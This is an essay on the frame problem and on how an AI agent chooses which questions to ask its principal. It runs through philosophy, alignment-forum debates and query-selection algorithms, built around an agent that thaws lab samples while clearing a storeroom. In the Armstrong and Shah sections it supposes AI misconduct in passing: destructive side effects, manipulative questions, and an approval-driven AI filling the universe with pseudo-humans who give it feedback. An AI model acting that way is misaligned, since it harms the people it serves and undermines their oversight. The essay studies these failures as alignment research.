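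Dreyfus thought this leads to a regress. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, a program has to interpret two dots in a picture. To take the dots for eyes, it must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must pick out the shape and the hair from the shadows and highlights, and these are relevant only in some wider context, such as a domestic scene where one expects faces. It must then recognise that scene as social rather than meteorological, or it might attend to the clouds and ignore the people. Identifying a context requires picking out relevant features, which in turn requires a wider context.

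Wheeler finds the same pattern in proposals to give an agent rules of thumb for each kind of situation. The agent needs a further rule to decide which rule applies, then another to choose that one, and so on. He also cites the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who argue that an agent cannot tell whether an item in memory is relevant until it has retrieved it, but retrieving everything is what the agent was trying to avoid.

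The regress may not be endless. Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, supposes that it ends somewhere, but thinks it is still harmful if it makes recognising a context impractically slow. Some classical AI researchers also expected it to end, and hoped to write enough rules to reach that point. Critics replied that their successes came from chess and other small worlds, where designers could settle in advance everything that might be relevant. Whether neural networks, which learn without such rules, escape the difficulty is a separate question. Clearing a storeroom is a narrow task, but nobody can settle in advance everything that might be relevant to it, since someone may have left anything in the boxes.

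Ransom worries about how long an agent would take to run through every possible context. But an agent that could do so instantly would still have to choose among them. "A room full of objects to remove" and "the place where somebody keeps what is left of a friend" are both true descriptions of the storeroom. The agent has to know something about people to see that the second should affect what it does with the boxes.

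### Beings to whom things already matter

Dreyfus drew his own answer from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who denied that people start with bare facts and add significance to them afterwards. Heidegger held that we first hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and that it takes an artificial frame of mind to hear pure noise. In an example of Wheeler's, a driver with a puncture finds a damaged tyre that has interrupted the journey, rather than a lump of rubber of a certain mass. Heidegger used the word *thrownness* for the way we always find ourselves already in a situation where things matter.

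On this view, a skilled person comes into a situation ready for what normally turns up in it. The skill does not consist of stored facts, so the person need not search for the relevant ones. Dreyfus therefore claimed, as quoted in Physics World's *Why Artificial Intelligence Has Brought Scientists and Philosophers Together*, that a Heideggerian approach to AI does not so much solve the frame problem as show why it never arises.

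Wheeler is sympathetic, but objects that cognitive scientists learn little from this until somebody explains what kind of mechanism could be thrown in this sense. His example is a female cricket looking for a mate, which Barbara Webb modelled with a robot. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer to a sound, so she can find a singing male by moving towards that side. The activity of two nerve cells between her ears and legs dies away at a rate that fits the rhythm of the male's song, so sounds with another rhythm fail to produce the right movement. No part of the cricket has to classify sounds and decide which are relevant, because the mechanism responds only to the male's song.

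The cricket's solution needs little computation and works well within a single kind of situation. Wheeler calls acting well within a context the *intra-context* problem, and distinguishes it from the *inter-context* problem of coping with an open-ended supply of new contexts. Ransom illustrates the second with a shopper who has no milk at home. This matters while she is at the supermarket, unless she is about to go on holiday, and it stops mattering if there is an earthquake. To handle such changes, Wheeler proposes systems in which each part continuously influences many others and they influence it, so that no component has to assign relevance to the rest. His proposal is more a direction for research than a working design.

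Dreyfus was not satisfied with the robots either. The encyclopedia reports that he complained the early ones "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in significance. According to the full title of Dreyfus (2007), *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, fixing that kind of AI would require making it more Heideggerian. He placed more hope in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on brain dynamics. In Freeman's account, past experience leaves the brain with a set of states that it tends to settle into, and these states classify the possible responses. Dreyfus said that when familiar ways of coping no longer work, our background familiarity with the world lets us step back and figure out what is relevant, but the encyclopedia points out that he did not explain how.

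Wheeler and Dreyfus also disagree about whether the machinery may contain internal representations. Dreyfus wanted none, but Wheeler wants to keep some. He describes a robot that steers towards a light by building a temporary map of nearby obstacles before each movement.

Whatever the mechanism, on the Heideggerian answer what an agent notices depends on what concerns it. The cricket responds to the right song because evolution shaped her to look for a mate, and the driver sees a damaged tyre because she wants to get somewhere. An agent that clears rooms for other people could become skilled in the same sense, going through doors and stacking boxes without deliberating about irrelevant facts, and still notice only that the freezer was heavy and in the way. It would also need a readiness to respond to what matters to the manager, the researcher upstairs and the dead colleague's family, which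 skill at moving furniture does not provide.

### Feelings as a guide

If an agent's concerns determine what it treats as relevant, emotions might be how they do it. Ransom traces the idea to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who argued that emotions keep us from being paralyzed by controlling which features of a situation stand out. Dennett called the idea promising but regretted that it had no concrete scheme for implementation. Timothy Ketelaar and Peter Todd held that emotions determine which information people attend to.

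The most detailed version builds on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They could still reason from ends to means, but they made poor decisions about their own lives and sometimes could not decide at all. Damasio proposed that experience normally attaches good or bad feelings to the options we consider, which highlight some options and quickly eliminate others. His patients could no longer call up these feelings. Dylan Evans used this idea to explain how we know when to stop thinking. He pictured deliberation as a tree in which each action branches into consequences and each consequence into more, and suggested that a strong enough feeling about a branch ends the search there.

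Ransom accepts that feelings can shorten deliberation once a person knows what sort of situation it is. She denies that feelings can identify the situation, because the feeling an object provokes depends on the context. A knife is a useful tool to someone cooking supper and a threat in other circumstances. An exam feels different to a student who has studied than to one who has not. She also cites Darwin's remark that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although neither soup nor beards are disgusting on their own. People must therefore recognise the context before the appropriate feeling can arise, so the feeling cannot explain how they recognise it. The obvious counterexample is a rabbit that runs from a hawk whatever it was doing before. Ransom replies that few things are as consistently bad for humans as hawks are for rabbits, and that bolting is too much like a reflex to explain flexible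 intelligence.

On Ransom's account, feelings explain only part of how people judge relevance, even within a known context. They do not explain why nobody on an ordinary salary considers commuting by private helicopter, and many decisions involve no feeling. People also do things they dread, such as speaking in public, and give up things they enjoy, such as cigarettes. Ransom concludes that emotions are one kind of heuristic among several. The objection about boundaries applies to them too, although a feeling, unlike a time limit, reflects something about what the person cares about.

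The patients complicate the view that one has to feel in order to judge what matters. Ransom reports that they managed their own lives badly but gave reasonable solutions to moral and social problems in the laboratory. If Damasio is right that they had lost the use of their markers, a person can work out what other people would care about without the feelings that normally go with it. But they may have learned to do this while their emotions still worked, and solving a problem presented in a laboratory may be easier than noticing one for oneself.

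## Whether asking the principal avoids the relevance problem

Dennett's robots had nobody to ask. The agent in the storeroom has a manager, and if it could leave every judgement about what matters to the manager, it would not have to make those judgements itself. The case against this hope is a short argument:

1. A useful agent can put only a few questions to its principal.
2. To ask only a few and still ask the right ones, it has to rank the unstated features by how much people would mind what happens to them.
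3. It cannot rank them that way without some grasp of human concerns.
4. So an agent that asks usefully already has some of the knowledge that asking was meant to replace.

The first three lines are premises and the fourth is the conclusion. The word "some" leaves open how much the agent has to know, and most of the disagreement among AI researchers is about that amount.

### What Christiano's agent has to guess

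Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns only motives. An aligned AI can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not recognise that it is bad. An agent that thaws the samples for any of these reasons still counts as aligned if it was trying to do what the manager wanted.

An assistant also has to rely on its best guesses when deciding whether to ask. In Christiano's example, an assistant that has to buy either apples or oranges should consider how important the decision is to the person, how confident it can be in its current guess, and how annoying the question would be. He adds that it may get this wrong too, for instance by not understanding when it may interrupt, and so keep quiet when it should have asked.

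Christiano therefore accepts the premises that questions must be few, because they annoy people, and that the assistant chooses them by guessing what the person cares about. But he denies that asking was meant to replace knowing what matters to the person. He wants to get the assistant's motive right first, and an assistant with the right motive can learn more about the person as it goes along.

This is a fair defence of his definition, but it does not help the samples. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, objected that separating motive from competence puts some urgent problems under competence and implies that they matter less. He meant problems such as protecting people's values from manipulation, but choosing which questions to ask also falls under competence. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the separation. He argued that an AI that tries to do what we want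 will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause something like human extinction, so his defence allows for mistakes like the thawed freezer.

The fruit example also starts after the difficult part. The assistant already faces a choice between two options and only has to decide whether to mention it. In the storeroom, the agent first has to notice that there is a choice to make about the freezer.

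### Armstrong and Shah

In 2021 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that nobody can make a powerful AI safe first and give it human values afterwards, because safety already depends on those values. We want the AI to avoid large or dangerous effects, but what counts as large depends on what we care about. Suppose an AI finds that its work has unbalanced the Earth slightly, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The storeroom has the same problem on a smaller scale, since carrying out sixty boxes moves far more matter than thawing a few racks of tubes.

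Shah agreed that "dangerous" is not independent of human values, but thought this a very weak conclusion, because any highly capable AI will know something about human values. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, already had a great deal of this knowledge, possibly more than he did. He rejected only the stronger claim that designers must build in all of human values. An AI could act like a well-motivated personal assistant, explaining the options and their consequences and asking which to take. If the person's answer depends on the order of the questions, the AI should ask how the person would like to be asked. If that fails, it can choose at random or take an average. If there is no time to ask, it can go by its best guess.

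Armstrong took up this proposal in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, comparing it to a scaled-up version of informed consent. He thought it potentially powerful, but only if the AI is already well motivated. An AI that cared only about meeting the feedback requirement might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who always give it feedback. A storeroom agent that cared only about approval would not need to go so far, since it could ask, "May I take out the old white cabinet?", and the manager might well say yes.

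Even a well-motivated AI has to know when to ask. Armstrong gives the example of an AI asking "Shall I move six cm to the right?" This is normally a pointless formality, but it is vitally important when a cat is trapped between the AI and the wall. Asking the person how to ask does not solve the problem, because nobody wants to discuss that before every small movement either. Armstrong concluded that an AI that already knows our preferences can ask good questions much more easily, and that it is not clear whether any other AI could ask them.

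In a footnote he imagines an AI that works from feedback and causes a disaster. He thinks we could probably trace the disaster to an answer the AI misinterpreted or to a manipulative or dangerous question. The freezer is a third case, in which the AI never asked the question. This failure is harder to find afterwards, because the record of the agent's conversation with the manager would contain nothing wrong.

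Shah answered in the comments that a human, Alice, who wants to help Bob could do everything Armstrong demands without knowing what Bob would prefer after ideal reflection. Armstrong replied that Alice could not help an alien sufficiently unlike her unless she understood how its mind works, because she would otherwise project human assumptions onto whatever it said and did. Shah thought that a very intelligent Alice could learn this and would be very conservative until she had. She would make mistakes, but no catastrophic ones unless the alien had very unusual values, such as holding that the worst possible thing is for anyone to utter a particular word. Armstrong was not convinced that she could learn it by observation, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and irrationality. He thought she would have to start with some assumptions about the alien, but left open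 whether a few trivial ones would be enough.

Both of them seem to be right, because their examples test different kinds of knowledge. Alice manages with Bob because she knows what people generally mind about, so she would hesitate over a box of old letters even before she had learned anything about him. With the alien she has no such knowledge, so, as in Shah's exception, it would never occur to her to ask whether she may say a certain word. Being conservative would not protect her either, since saying a word seems about as harmless as anything she could do.

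### How much the agent has to know

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, took a position close to Shah's. He imagined an AI that makes tea for its supervisor and does nothing when no option seems clearly acceptable. So that it wouldn't always do nothing, he would also motivate it to find out whether a plan that looks problematic is acceptable, probably by asking. Armstrong replied that judging which trade-offs are acceptable in making a cup of tea would require the AI to know so many of our preferences that it might as well be fully aligned.

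Byrnes disagreed about the effort involved. He thought that an AI could watch a lot of YouTube videos and form a decent concept of what people widely regard as uncontroversial. More complicated norms would require more videos, but getting the AI to act on the concept would take its designers no more effort. Learning one particular person's preferences, with all their oddities, would take a lot more.

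In Byrnes's scheme, the AI would carry out a plan only if it bore less than a 1% resemblance to ideas such as "I'm causing destruction" or "the supervisor wouldn't like this". Unplugging an appliance and wheeling it outside is ordinary when clearing a room and doesn't much resemble destruction. The check on what the supervisor would like could stop the agent, but only if the agent realises that the supervisor would not like thawed samples. Byrnes's safeguard therefore assumes the third premise, and he claims that the necessary grasp of human concerns is easy to acquire.

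Another commenter suggested that it may be easier to recognise that an effect is morally neutral than that it is an improvement. Armstrong replied that most acts involve trade-offs, so an AI has to know about both the good and the bad to weigh them. That is true of an agent that decides everything by itself, but an agent that can ask may leave the weighing to its principal. It needs to recognise that losing some samples is not neutral, but not to work out whether an empty room by Friday is worth the loss. Asking does reduce what the agent needs to know here, though it must still know enough to notice the loss.

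### Ranking by something other than human concerns

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists "prioritizing what to query" among the standard difficulties for an advanced agent that checks things with its user. In the discussion below the entry, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI alignment, debated whether an agent can carry out instructions without predicting what the user would object to.

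Christiano thought that asking the principal does not avoid the relevance problem. He saw little hope for an order such as "do no harm" unless the agent could predict what the user would describe as a harm. He also thought that consulting a person every time would soon become impractical. People would need AI systems to help them with the larger decisions, those systems would have to consult people in turn, and the human effort could grow exponentially. He preferred an agent that usually acts on its guess about what the user would say and only occasionally asks. Such an agent relies mostly on its knowledge of the user, which asking was supposed to make unnecessary.

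Yudkowsky expected some parts of what people want to be much easier to learn than others. An agent might make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. It would try not to affect things needlessly, and it would tell the user about any large effects it expected. He accepted that it would avoid some harmless effects and ask the user some unnecessary questions, which relaxes the first premise. His reply is also an argument against the second, because the agent would rank effects by their size and not by whether people mind them. But Armstrong's planets example is a reason to doubt that size can be measured usefully without reference to what people care about.

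A designer could also fix some of the questions in advance. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AI that someone could safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. Among other things, it should check with the user before it develops new technology or takes over new resources. An agent with such a rule does not have to rank anything at the time. The rule "Ask before you unplug something" would have saved the samples but not the letters, and somebody who knows what tends to go wrong has to choose the rule.

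A third suggestion appears in a forum discussion, *Is designing “consider the designer’s ideals” in an AI difficult?*. One participant proposed teaching an AI what its designers want the way one teaches a program to read handwriting, and above all training it to ask for clarification in ambiguous cases. A reply went further than the argument above and argued that a designer who has to answer the AI's questions has already done something wrong. Still, the handwriting comparison shows how an agent can have a reason to ask without knowing anything about human concerns. If a badly written letter could be an "a" or an "o", the program finds the two readings about equally likely and can ask which is right. The agent has no such reason to ask about the freezer, because the request to clear the storeroom plainly covers it.

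### When what matters changes

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses the frame problem to argue against every attempt to give an AI a fixed representation of human values, whether a reward function, a set of written principles or a learned model of preferences. His *extended frame problem* is that an AI's own activity will produce situations that any such representation fits badly, because the AI cannot foresee what will be relevant in them.

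One of his examples concerns consent. Developers train an assistant to get the user's explicit approval before it does anything consequential. The assistant then becomes part of its users' lives, and they come to trust it so much that they approve things they would never have approved otherwise. Explicit approval and free choice seemed to be the same thing during training, but now users can approve something without freely choosing it, and the original training does not enable the assistant to tell the difference.

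An agent that keeps asking is less exposed to this problem than one with a fixed set of values, because it gets new answers each time. If the laboratory's priorities change, the manager can say so. Spizzirri discusses deferring to people on each decision as a way for an AI to choose when values conflict, and objects that this does not scale. That is another argument for the first premise, but it applies only to an agent that asks about everything. He also considers updating the AI's values continually to keep up with change, and objects that this turns "a static trap into a moving trap", since the next change in people's concepts will make each new version out of date.

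This second objection does apply to agents that ask, because whatever determines their questions can go out of date even if the answers do not. Spizzirri observes that the difference between human and AI writing became a live ethical question only when millions of people began to generate text with AI. Suppose an assistant learned what to ask about before then, and a user wants help with a letter of condolence. The assistant might ask about the tone, the length and the names, but never whether the family would mind that a machine had written it. The user's answers to those questions would not help it notice the omission. It would find out only if the user happened to raise the issue or somebody complained afterwards.

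How much this matters depends on the job. An agent that spends a week clearing a storeroom will not change anyone's idea of what is irreplaceable. The extended frame problem is serious for agents that work for a long time or affect many people, and least serious for the narrow tasks where people propose to rely on asking. The consent example is more worrying even for these tasks, because a manager who has come to trust the agent may approve what it asks without reading it.

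Spizzirri has two further arguments against fixed representations of value. Facts about what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose, and some human values conflict without any common scale for comparing them. If he is right, no formal representation of human values can be complete. But an agent does not need a complete one to ask about the samples. It has to predict that somebody would object to losing them, which it can do without deciding what is right.

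### Three meanings of "a grasp of human concerns"

The third premise is ambiguous, because an agent could have a grasp of human concerns in at least three senses:

- *A rough list* of the kinds of thing people mind about, such as living things, keepsakes, work that took years, other people's property, privacy and physical danger.
- *A sense of the stakes*, which lets the agent judge that losing the only copy of something is usually worse than losing one of many.
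- *A model of this principal*, which covers what this particular manager values, knows and has already decided.

Without the rough list, the agent would have no reason to pick out the warming tubes and ignore the pale rectangle on the wall. But the list alone picks out too much. If twenty of the sixty boxes hold somebody's papers or belongings, there are 21 things worth asking about, including the freezer. Suppose the manager answers three questions, the median in the picture experiment by M R and colleagues. If the agent chooses them at random, it will ask about the freezer only one time in seven.

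Even a crude sense of the stakes improves these odds. An agent that asks first about irreplaceable items would put the samples near the top. It would also put the letters there if it had looked into that box and understood what they were.

The argument does not require a model of the principal. The agent asks in order to learn most of what such a model would contain, such as whether the samples are duplicates or whether the family has already taken the letters it wants. A model of the manager would still help the agent judge how annoying a question would be, as Christiano's assistant has to do. It would also reveal concerns that no general list includes. The order of the boxes means nothing in most storerooms, but this manager may have no other index to their contents. An agent with only a list and a sense of the stakes would shuffle the boxes without asking.

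The list and the stakes cover Armstrong's trapped cat, because nearly everyone would mind if a robot crushed a cat. Armstrong also wants the AI's questions to bring out our genuine preferences, and some of them to get answers close to those our idealised selves would give. That would take a detailed model of the person, but the agent would use it to phrase a question and interpret the answer, after it had already picked the subject. Byrnes makes the same division when he estimates that general norms take little effort to learn and one person's peculiarities take a lot.

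The agent's grasp does not have to resemble a human's either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* draws a comparison with image models, which seem to classify pictures in somewhat non-human ways and make mistakes people would not, but may still be reliable enough. An agent could likewise sort the contents of a storeroom by cues no person would use, as long as the samples and the letters came out near the top.

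The argument therefore shows that an agent with a narrow task needs to understand more than the task, though it may still be able to manage with much less than everything people value. Armstrong agrees that an AI does not need to know all of human values, as long as it knows enough to work out the rest when needed.

### What would settle the disagreement

Shah's remark about GPT-3 concerns what a model knows, but Dennett's first robot knew that the bomb was on the wagon and failed to act on it. For Shah to be right about cases like the storeroom, language models would have to ask about the freezer without a hint, within the few questions a busy manager will answer, and not ask about it when it is empty. The argument's conclusion would then be true but harmless, because the models would have learned what they needed to know in training.

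Yudkowsky's approach would work only if some measure that does not depend on what people care about picked out the samples but not the dust or the pale rectangle.

Armstrong's doubts would gain support if models could say, when asked, that people care whether samples thaw, but did not raise the subject themselves. They would also gain support if models asked sensibly about common concerns but missed so many private ones that only a detailed model of each principal would help. All three positions assume that the agent represents the freezer's contents, since it cannot rank a feature it does not represent.

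## Choosing questions by their expected value

Suppose the agent does represent the samples and thinks that somebody might want them. Whether it should interrupt the manager then depends on how likely that is, how bad the loss would be and how much a question costs. Decision theory combines these in the *value of information*, which is how much better the agent expects to do with an answer than without it:

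value of asking = expected loss of the best action without the answer − expected loss when the answer comes first

An expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. The agent asks a question if its value exceeds its cost. With several questions to choose from, it picks the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and it stops asking when no question's value exceeds its cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this rule to language-model agents and trace the idea to work in the 1960s by the decision theorists Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard.

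### The freezer in numbers

Suppose that unplugging the freezer costs 1,000 if the samples matter and nothing if they do not. Leaving it where it is costs 20 either way, because the decorators have to work around it. A question costs 2 in the manager's time. If the agent puts the chance that the samples matter at 0.05, the calculation goes like this:

1. Without an answer, unplugging has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and leaving the freezer costs 20. The best action is to leave it, at a loss of 20.
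2. With an answer, the agent leaves the freezer if the samples matter and unplugs it if they do not. The expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1.
3. The value of asking is 20 − 1 = 19, which is more than 2, so the agent asks.

If the agent puts the chance at 0.001, unplugging has an expected loss of 1, so this is now the best action without an answer. An answer would cut the expected loss to 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. The value of asking is 0.98, which is less than 2, so the agent unplugs the freezer without asking.

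The same steps give the range of the chance, p, over which asking is worthwhile. Below p = 0.02, the agent would unplug the freezer if it could not ask, so the value of asking is 1,000p − 20p = 980p, which exceeds 2 once p is above about 0.002. Above p = 0.02, the agent would leave the freezer alone, so the value is 20 − 20p, which exceeds 2 as long as p is below 0.9. Asking is therefore worthwhile when p is between about 0.002 and 0.9. Its value is highest, at 19.6, when p = 0.02, where the agent has no reason to prefer either action.

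Outside this range, the agent does not ask. Above 0.9, it is sure enough that the samples matter to leave the freezer running. Below 0.002, it unplugs the freezer and will occasionally be wrong. The rule accepts these errors because in a thousand storerooms with a chance of 0.001 each, the agent would spend 2,000 on questions to prevent, on average, one loss of 1,000.

Dong and colleagues contrast the rule with agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a threshold. At p = 0.05, the agent is 95% sure that nobody wants the samples. With a 90% threshold, it would unplug the freezer without asking, because the threshold doesn't depend on what is at stake.

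The manager may also answer carelessly. The general formula accounts for this by computing what the agent would believe after each possible answer and averaging over the answers. Suppose that when the samples matter, the manager still says "yes, unplug it" one time in ten. At p = 0.05, the value of asking drops from 19 to about 14, and asking remains worthwhile until the manager makes this mistake about one time in three.

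### The probability and the loss are the relevance judgement

The rule also ranks questions. The numbers below are invented, like those for the freezer, and the value in the last column is calculated from the other three.

| What happens | Chance that somebody minds | Loss if they do | Cost of avoiding it | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The samples thaw | 0.05 | 1,000 | 20 | 19 |
| The colleague's letters go to recycling | 0.3 | 500 | 5 | 3.5 |
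| Old invoices go to recycling | 0.02 | 50 | 5 | 0.9 |
| The boxes lose their order | 0.01 | 40 | 10 | 0.3 |
| A pale rectangle appears on the wall | 0.001 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

If each question carries a penalty of 2, the agent asks about the samples, then the letters, and then stops. The letters score much lower than the samples, even though the agent thinks somebody is more likely to want the letters, because keeping one box is little trouble. An agent that could not reach the manager would put the letters aside. The question about the rectangle is worth nothing, however likely it is that somebody minds, because the agent would not accept a loss of 20 to avoid a loss of 5.

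The samples rank first because the agent assigned them a chance of 0.05 and a loss of 1,000 before calculating anything. If it had valued them at 15, the cost of new plastic tubes, asking about them would have been worth nothing at any probability, because the agent would have unplugged the freezer whatever the manager said. If it had recorded the letters as "paper, 12 kilograms", with a chance of 0.01 and a loss of 20, the value of asking about them would have fallen from 3.5 to 0.15. To fill in the two middle columns and the chances, the agent has to know what people care about and how much. The formula does not supply this grasp of human concerns, which the argument about asking requires.

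The formula shows that a rough estimate can be enough to decide whether to ask. The agent should ask about the freezer at any chance between 0.002 and 0.9, so an estimate of 0.05 can be wrong by a factor of 18 in either direction without changing the decision. Ranking many questions correctly takes more accurate estimates, which matters when the manager will answer only three.

The agent can treat reading a label or searching a folder in the same way, as a source of information that takes some time or effort to use. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) connects this choice to the economics of search, where the value of further information determines both the order of the search and when to stop. Each failed search makes the next a little less likely to succeed. But searching leaves the person free to help with other tasks, and an agent that asks can keep working while it waits.

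### Answers that change nothing

An answer has value only through what the agent does with it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a slightly broader condition, that an answer can have positive value only if it changes the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the quality of its later options. Permissions matter separately from beliefs because a manager's "yes" can allow something the agent was already sure was harmless.

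Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give examples from planning tasks in which an operator knows facts that the agent's records lack. In one, a sweet manufacturer's records list outdated prices for two ingredients. The correct price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The correct price of maltose changes the best blend, so that question is worth asking.

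Facts can also sound equally important but differ in value. In a task about planning rides with two vehicles, both have to be back earlier than the records state, but only vehicle 1's earlier deadline changes the best plan. The four language models that Tang and colleagues tested uncovered facts that changed the plan only slightly more often than they uncovered similar-sounding facts that didn't.

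The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. Learning that no ride may last more than 25 minutes makes no difference to an agent that has only the records. But if an agent knows every hidden fact except this rule, its safest plan can turn out 14% worse than the best one. An agent that evaluates each question separately may therefore dismiss one that would matter once it had the answer to another.

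In the storeroom, the question about the samples loses its value if the freezer is bolted to the wall, because the freezer will stay where it is and keep running. An agent that learns about the bolts first can avoid asking the manager.

### Questions about side effects

Before language-model agents existed, researchers wrote algorithms that choose questions in small artificial worlds. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) considered a robot that must turn off a switch across a room. The quickest path crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. Other paths involve moving a box that may hold something fragile, or opening a door. The user has not said whether any of this is acceptable, perhaps because, as the researchers write, people may wrongly assume that the agent has common sense about things like cats and vases.

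The robot starts with a complete model of what its actions do and a list of the room's features, sorted into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It won't change a feature it is unsure about until the user permits it. It already has a slow path that changes none of these uncertain features, and it may ask a single query about a limited number of features to find a better path.

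The algorithm first discards features that could not affect the plan. It finds the best path for the different combinations of permissions and keeps only the features that at least one of these paths would change. This removes one of the boxes and one of the doors, because the robot would leave them alone whatever the user said.

The algorithm then chooses among the remaining features by *minimax regret*. The regret of a query is how much worse the robot ends up than if it had asked the best alternative query, and the algorithm picks the query whose worst possible regret is smallest. Suppose the robot can ask about only one feature. The safe path takes ten minutes, the path over the carpet takes two, and the path that moves the box takes six. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that crossing it is forbidden but moving the box was allowed, which wastes four minutes. If it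 asks about the box, the worst case is that moving it is forbidden but crossing the carpet was allowed, which wastes eight, so the robot asks about the carpet.

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. They measured the time taken to choose a query and the worst-case regret. The algorithm always found a query as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and it took less time. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The trials involved no people, and the robot did not have to discover that it should ask about carpets.

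Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but the agent still has to judge relevance when it decides which losses are possible. In the freezer example, the worst regret is 980 for unplugging the freezer and 20 for leaving it on, so the agent would leave it on and would give up to 20 for an answer, however unlikely it is that the samples matter. If the agent allows that any of the sixty boxes might hold something worth 1,000, then every box is worth asking about once leaving it behind would mean a loss of more than 2.

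The storeroom also differs from the switch task in having no slow but safe plan. To empty the room, the agent has to move everything in it, so everything is relevant in the sense of the 2018 paper. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) considered agents that begin without a safe plan and ask about one feature at a time until they find an acceptable plan or prove that there is none. Such an agent needs the same kind of feature list, plus the probability that the user would allow each feature to change.

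Their main example fits the storeroom well. Suppose the agent can empty the room by moving the boxes to the corridor or to the yard, and both plans also involve moving the freezer. The chance that the manager will allow the agent to move the freezer is 0.5, and the chance is 0.6 for the corridor and 0.6 for the yard. It is better to ask about the freezer first, because a "no" rules out both plans at once. This takes 1.7 questions on average. A natural alternative is to take the plan most likely to be acceptable and ask first about its most promising part, the corridor or the yard, but this takes 2.24 questions on average.

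Finding the best order exactly soon becomes too slow. With 14 carpets on a grid, it took about 41 seconds for each question. Zhang and colleagues devised two shortcuts that came close to the best order with much less computation. Their simulations again assumed that the user's answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

If an agent takes "clear the storeroom" as a complete account of what the manager wants, it assigns zero probability to the samples mattering and asks nothing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for an agent to be unsure about the right things. The designer writes a *reward function*, a formula that scores outcomes and so sets the agent's goal. The agent treats this formula as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer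 had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. It favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her formula contains no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the formula literally drives straight through. Their method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a formula if it leads to behaviour she likes in the world she is designing for:

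P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the training world)

Here β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer what she probably wants from the formula she wrote. Because the training world had no lava, Alice would have written the same formula whether her true reward penalises lava or ignores it. Her formula therefore gives no evidence about lava, and the robot's estimate of what she wants includes that uncertainty.

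The method takes as input the training world, a set of features and a *prior*, meaning a probability for each possible reward function before the robot sees Alice's. It outputs updated probabilities and does not choose any questions. In the experiments, the robot sampled some reward functions from these probabilities and planned for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on maps that were 5% lava. Even without a lava detector, it entered lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that took the stated reward literally.

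Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot, which avoids whatever is unfamiliar, also avoids unexpected benefits such as a pot of gold. They expected that using the method well would depend on asking the designer follow-up questions.

Suppose the agent has cleared many storerooms that held only boxes and furniture, and the instruction "clear it" worked well each time. By the same reasoning, the agent can conclude that the instruction gives it no information about running freezers. But then its probability that the samples matter stays at the prior, whether that was 0.05 or 0.001, and it is equally uninformed about everything else it has not met in a storeroom before.

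*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added questions to inverse reward design. In its example, Alice sets up an assistant to buy flights but forgets to penalise overnight ones, because the assistant never wrongly chose one during testing. The system asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would select a cheap overnight flight and one that would select a more expensive daytime flight. Her choice reveals how much she dislikes flying at night.

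The system picks the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. Unlike the value of information, this measure ignores what the agent will do with the answer. Suppose the agent in the storeroom thinks the manager is equally likely to want the boxes stacked by size or by date. Asking which would resolve one bit of uncertainty. If the agent thinks there is a 0.05 chance that the samples matter, asking about them would resolve only about 0.29 bits on average, so an agent that went by information gain would ask about the stacking first.

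Mindermann and colleagues gave their system a list of 20 features and up to a million possible reward functions. They measured how much worse its choices in new situations were than the best available. Choosing questions actively worked much better than choosing them at random or using the 2017 method alone. But a program simulated Alice's answers with the same formula that the system used to interpret them, so the system had an exactly correct model of its user.

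### Goals that seem too inevitable to mention

The methods so far start from a list of features. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., AAAI 2026) instead derives its candidates from a theory of why people leave things out. For example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum. She would like to see the river and the city centre on the way, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks every route crosses the river and passes through the centre. The agent knows about the metro, so it can take her to the museum without showing her either.

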